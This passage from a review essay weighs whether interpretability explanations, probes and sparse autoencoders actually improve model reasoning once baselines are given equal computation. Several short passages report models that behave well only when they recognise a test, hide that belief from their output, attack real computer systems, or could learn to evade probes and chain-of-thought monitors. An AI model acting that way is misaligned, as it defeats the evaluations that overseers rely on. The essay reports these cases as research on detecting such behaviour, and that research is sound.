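Reasons should help most when a plan has many places to go wrong. Suppose a plan depends on ten separate decisions and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A fresh attempt succeeds with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so a few retries have a fair chance of producing a working plan. With 100 decisions, the probability is about one in five billion. A typical attempt would contain 20 mistakes, and a verifier that identified them one at a time could lead to a working plan in about 20 rounds.

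This calculation assumes that each repair leaves the rest of the plan intact. In graph colouring, changing one point's colour can create a clash elsewhere, which may be why error reports were no better than fresh attempts there. The model also has to interpret the report correctly enough to fix the plan. The explanation helps little if the model could easily have found the fault without it, or usually succeeds on the second attempt anyway.

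These experiments tested error reports and lists of legal moves, but not full contrastive explanations or the smallest correction to a model's rules. A direct test would use planning problems that a current model fails on most attempts. After each failure, the model would be told only that it failed, or be given the unmet precondition, the legal alternatives with or without their consequences, or a correction to the rule it seems to be breaking. Comparing these conditions with fresh attempts that use the same total number of tokens would show whether any of the explanations helps more than trying again.

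### Explaining a whole agent run

Retrying is less attractive for an agent, a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps, because the agent can't always take back an email or a payment. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) review explanation methods for agents and find that most cover isolated steps. They propose a standard record for each run, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which includes a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of each tool, and hashes (short codes that show whether anyone has altered the evidence).

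Such a record could help an auditor reconstruct what happened, but Raza and colleagues haven't tested it. Even a complete log doesn't identify which of 200 steps caused a failure. To fix the failure, a developer also needs to know what each step depended on.

Conventional planning has a partial solution, which comes from asking why a plan needs to change. Fox and colleagues describe ROSPlan, a system for robots that collects the fixed facts and objects that a plan's preconditions rely on. When one of them changes, ROSPlan alerts the planner. In the version of the puzzle with glue, the plan relies on C being loose. If C became stuck after the planner had finished, ROSPlan would alert the planner before the hand tried to lift C.

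A language model agent could list such dependencies as it plans. An agent that books a trip might record that its Monday schedule assumes the museum is open, and a program could check this before the agent pays for the train. But the agent could easily leave out an assumption, because it has no formal preconditions that a program could use to compile the list. Researchers could measure how often the agent omits assumptions by changing one fact during a run and checking whether the agent had listed it.

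## Testing whether an explanation improves anything

Keeping a complete list of its assumptions doesn't necessarily make an agent better at booking trips. Papers on explanation methods often merge three questions that need separate tests:

1. Is the explanation faithful? Researchers can alter the parts it names and check whether the output changes as expected, which is what perturbation curves measure.
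2. Does it predict failures? On new problems, it should pick out wrong answers better than the difficulty of the question or the wording of the answer does.
3. Does acting on it make the model better than the best alternative at the same cost?

A method that does well on one test may do badly on another. Yuan and colleagues' best probe predicted wrong answers well, but majority voting was better at choosing between solutions. Giving extra weight to tokens that receive more attention improved training, although attention is doubtful evidence that a token caused the model's output.

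### What a fair comparison needs

A developer deciding whether to adopt a method mostly needs an answer to the third question, and the cost is easy to undercount. It includes labelling data, training probes or autoencoders, and searching for the best layer and strength. If a method costs $F$ once and $c$ for each of $N$ problems, a baseline without those initial costs should get

$$b = c + \frac{F}{N}$$

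per problem. Suppose $F$ is equivalent to writing 10 million tokens and $c$ to writing 500. Over 1,000 test problems, the baseline should get 10,500 tokens for each. Over a million problems, it should get only 510. A method can therefore lose in a small experiment and still be worthwhile in a product with many users.

The baseline should also be the strongest method that uses no interpretability, because almost any method looks useful against a weak baseline. The strongest method might be more attempts, a majority vote, a better prompt or fine-tuning on the same labelled examples.

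A random control tests whether the explanation's content matters. Researchers can add a random direction of the same length as the steering vector, shuffle the attribution scores, or restart the model at a random step. If the control works equally well, the benefit came from disturbing the model or giving it another attempt. The control needs the same search over settings as the method. The back-patching experiment had no such control.

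Researchers should choose all these settings on one set of problems and measure the result on others, including at least one kind of task not used during development. They should also count the correct answers that the method makes wrong and test the model on unrelated tasks, because a repair can damage the model. For example, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. That estimate is old, but a repair that replaces activations in this way could easily do more harm than good.

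### An apparent gain that disappears

Suppose a model attempts 200 new planning puzzles and writes 4,000 tokens for each. It always solves 60 of them, never solves another 60, and has a 25% chance of solving each of the other 80 on any attempt. On its first attempt at each puzzle, it solves $60 + 20 = 80$ puzzles on average, or 40%.

A plan checker identifies the failed attempts. The researchers use attribution to score the steps in each one, then have the model rewrite the attempt from the step that seems to have done the most harm onward. The model now solves 104 puzzles, or 52%, so a paper could report a gain of 12 percentage points.

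Scoring the steps takes as much computation as writing 6,000 tokens, and the new ending averages another 2,000. With those 8,000 tokens, the model could instead have made two fresh attempts at each failed puzzle. Each attempt has a 25% chance of success on 60 of these puzzles, so the model would solve $60 \times (1 - 0.75^2) \approx 26$ of them, for a total of 106.

| Condition | Extra tokens per failed puzzle | Puzzles solved |
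|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 0 | 80 (40%) |
| Restart at a random step | 2,000 | 92 (46%) |
| Restart at the step with the worst score | 8,000 | 104 (52%) |
| Two fresh attempts | 8,000 | 106 (53%) |

The scores in this example contain useful information, because restarting where they indicate solves 12 more puzzles than restarting at random, but they take too much computation to obtain. If a probe could produce equally good scores for the equivalent of 100 tokens, the guided restart would take 2,100 tokens and still solve 104 puzzles, whereas one fresh attempt would take 4,000 tokens and bring the total to only 95.

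The difference between 104 and 106 could easily be due to chance. To detect a true difference of two points with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 10,000 puzzles for each method, or fewer if both methods attempt the same ones.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made this kind of comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They expected a classifier that used only a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

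The researchers used activations from Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safeguards). On a final test with different datasets and jailbreaks, an ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999. A classifier based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data well. With about 20 features, the classifier did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but was worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

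The autoencoders had also discarded relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

The linear probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement, so this test could show only whether the autoencoders matched it. The autoencoders did help reveal that only the harmless training set contained questions, because one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

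*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoder features with simpler classifiers on many datasets. The features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of simpler classifiers brought no consistent gain. Simpler methods could also find the accidental patterns that the features revealed. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about this research, describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared when the researchers worked hard on the baseline.

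Smith and colleagues reduced their own work on sparse autoencoders, but still expected the method to help people explore puzzling behaviour when they don't know in advance what to look for. Their experiments tested detection, not reasoning, so they don't prove that autoencoder features can't improve reasoning. They do show that interpretable features can perform worse than a simple probe. Circuit-based Reasoning Verification still needs a stronger comparison with such a probe.

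#### Random features that score almost as well

The usual measures of quality may be too easy to satisfy, which may partly explain the earlier optimism. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. In the more realistic version, where some directions appeared much more often than others, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

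The researchers then trained autoencoders on activations from real models, including Gemma-2-2B. They restricted part of each autoencoder to random values, or values close to them, and let the rest learn.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, as rated by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
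| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is strong evidence against treating a high score as proof that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts, but weaker evidence that training finds nothing. In the least restricted version, each feature's direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It could still reach a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore change the "random" features considerably. The fully frozen versions are stricter controls, and a reasoning feature should outperform them before anyone uses it for steering.

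### Two laboratories turn to practical goals

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team argued for making usefulness the general standard. The team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now chooses problems that could help make advanced AI safe. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks where success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. The team thinks they learned too little from much of their 2024 work on autoencoders because they measured reconstruction error, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for the features to be useful.

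Their main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They found that the original result was misleading without needing a full account of the network.

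*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and developing more complicated ones only when those fail. It still allows exploratory work, with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check whether the discovery matters.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had moved from its long-term programme of fully explaining networks to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

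Lindsey gives reasons based on newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents such as its models' attacks on real computer systems, where the central question is often what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

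DeepMind's team changed direction partly because it was disappointed with its earlier methods, whereas Lindsey describes a growing need for interpretability, so Anthropic's update is not another negative result.

### The case for understanding first

A reply posted under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that demanding a practical purpose leads researchers away from major discoveries. It gives the example of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might bring practical benefits within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods avoid. If both compete on the same benchmark, the research that scores well survives, even if other research explains more.

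This is a good argument for funding some research without a deadline. That research still needs controls, because a claim to understand a network can also be tested. An explanation should predict what happens after an intervention better than a random or much simpler explanation does. Famous successes are also a biased sample, since most of the curiosity-driven projects that led nowhere are forgotten.

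*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, is a current example of basic research that might change practice. In it, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons combine unrelated concepts. That evidence is the usual reason for training sparse autoencoders. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B and judged that about 90% had one main function, while only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

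In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) have since tested plain neurons on practical tasks in open models. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. If that holds for reasoning, developers could avoid training a large auxiliary network, which would sharply reduce $F$ in the cost formula.

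Companies are also still interested in the ambitious version. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

CreditFilter suggests a compromise, because its training rule came from a single causal measurement. Its developers might have rejected that measurement if they had required its benefits to justify running it on every batch. A fair test of basic research would therefore count the methods it leads to, although these can take years to appear.

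### What this means for better reasoning

Improving reasoning isn't either team's main goal, so researchers who want better reasoning can't assume that the largest laboratories will develop the methods. Many of the teams' tools should still help. Investigators explaining why an agent attacked a real system have to find which facts influenced its decision and whether it represented the evidence against that decision, and someone studying a failed plan has much the same task.

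Reasoning also suits DeepMind's standard unusually well. In mathematics and formal planning, the proxy task can be the real task, because a program can check the answers and researchers can measure the computation used. Safety researchers often have to invent a substitute task because they hope never to observe the danger itself. Researchers who study reasoning therefore have less excuse for reporting only a better attribution score.

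The safety work could also conflict with attempts to improve reasoning. A probe that detects bad intentions is valuable as long as training doesn't teach the model to avoid it. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning made shortcuts harder to see without making them rarer, and training against signals from activations might have a similar effect. Developers who use a probe to guide training should keep a separate detector that they never use in training, and check whether the two still agree.

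### Measures beyond one model's answer

Better measures could show whether an intervention improved the reasoning or only the final answer. In a newer test, *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) took chains of thought from one model and removed any direct statement of the answer. Five open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, then answered using the same text. The paper measured consistency, or how often two models gave the same answer.

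Sharing a chain raised consistency from a baseline of 25% to as much as 66% on 100 problems that required calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes. Consistency rose from 54% to 62% on a second benchmark, in which the models had to work out the rule behind five examples. The best chains came from a procedure in which several models proposed each short passage and another model chose the one it scored as most likely.

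Models can agree on wrong answers. Average accuracy on the clinical problems did not exceed 40% in any condition. Two models can't both be right more often than the models are right on average, so when they agreed 66% of the time, at least 26 percentage points of that agreement must have been on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 45% without any reasoning to 24% with reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

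Reinforcement learning can raise consistency among the models that read a model's reasoning chains without raising their accuracy. After Pal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on clinical calculations, consistency among the models reading its chains rose from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30%. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in the same way, both consistency and accuracy rose.

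In one study, 15 people also rated the more consistent chains higher. They did not have to use the text they rated, and the study compared only four sources of reasoning.

Cross-model consistency measures whether a text leads other models to a particular answer. It can't show what caused the first model's answer, because a persuasive argument for a hinted option could pass the test. Its best use for developers may be finding reasoning chains with missing steps. If other models read a correct solution and reach several different answers, the text probably leaves out something the first model used.

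#### Checking the computation as well

Other measures examine what happened inside the model. Pan and colleagues describe work by Yang and colleagues on questions that combine two facts. Researchers could find the intermediate fact in the model's activations when it combined the two facts, but not when it used a memorised shortcut. In arithmetic, Lin and colleagues found models that ignored the order of operations. These models did well on problems with a fixed layout but failed when the researchers shuffled the statements.

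A benchmark could report how many answers are correct and how many of those depend on the right intermediate result. To measure the second number, researchers would replace the intermediate result in the model's activations and check whether the answer changes as it should. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the answer changes as it should for 50 of those. If training raises the first number to 90 but leaves the second at 50, the model may have learned shortcuts for the ten additional questions.

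The second number is a lower bound, because the replacement can fail for technical reasons. The model may also have found a legitimate method that the researchers didn't expect. The number is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a model than for judging one alone. Researchers need to confirm any difference with shuffled or reworded problems.

### From short problems to hours of work

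Most experiments that connect explanations with better reasoning use open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and many use 8 billion or fewer. The problems usually take a few thousand tokens to solve, whereas the strongest systems of late 2026 work for hours, running programs, searching for information and editing files.

Model size may explain the smaller part of this gap. Anthropic's researchers have already studied the activations of large commercial models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic's researchers used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was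 being tested, but its output did not mention this. In a separate benchmark, agents with this tool were better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The descriptions can still be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether techniques like those used in the work on neurons apply to models with unpublished architectures.

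A more basic problem is that resampling takes much more computation on longer runs. It needs new continuations from every step, and a longer run has both more steps and longer continuations, so the computation grows with the square of the run's length. Resampling a 200-sentence chain requires the model to write about 58 million tokens. A million-token run with sentences of the same length would require about 1.7 trillion.

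Running even a single continuation is difficult when the agent uses tools. To restart an agent from its 200th action, researchers have to restore every file and web page to its state at that moment, which isn't always possible. The agent may also have replaced its earlier work with a summary. An early mistake can then influence a later action through the summary, and an attribution method that covers only the current context would miss the original reasoning where the mistake was made. Many long tasks also lack an automatic check of the result.

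For these reasons, a gain on short mathematics problems is weak evidence about long agent runs. Explanations might be more useful in long runs, since repeating a whole run takes hours, while repeating a school mathematics problem takes seconds. They might also be much less accurate. Researchers could start testing this with one open model in a simulated environment that they can save and restore at any point. They would give the model tasks of about 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 tokens, apply the same explanation-guided restart to each, and compare the results with those of random restarts and fresh attempts that use the same amount of computation.
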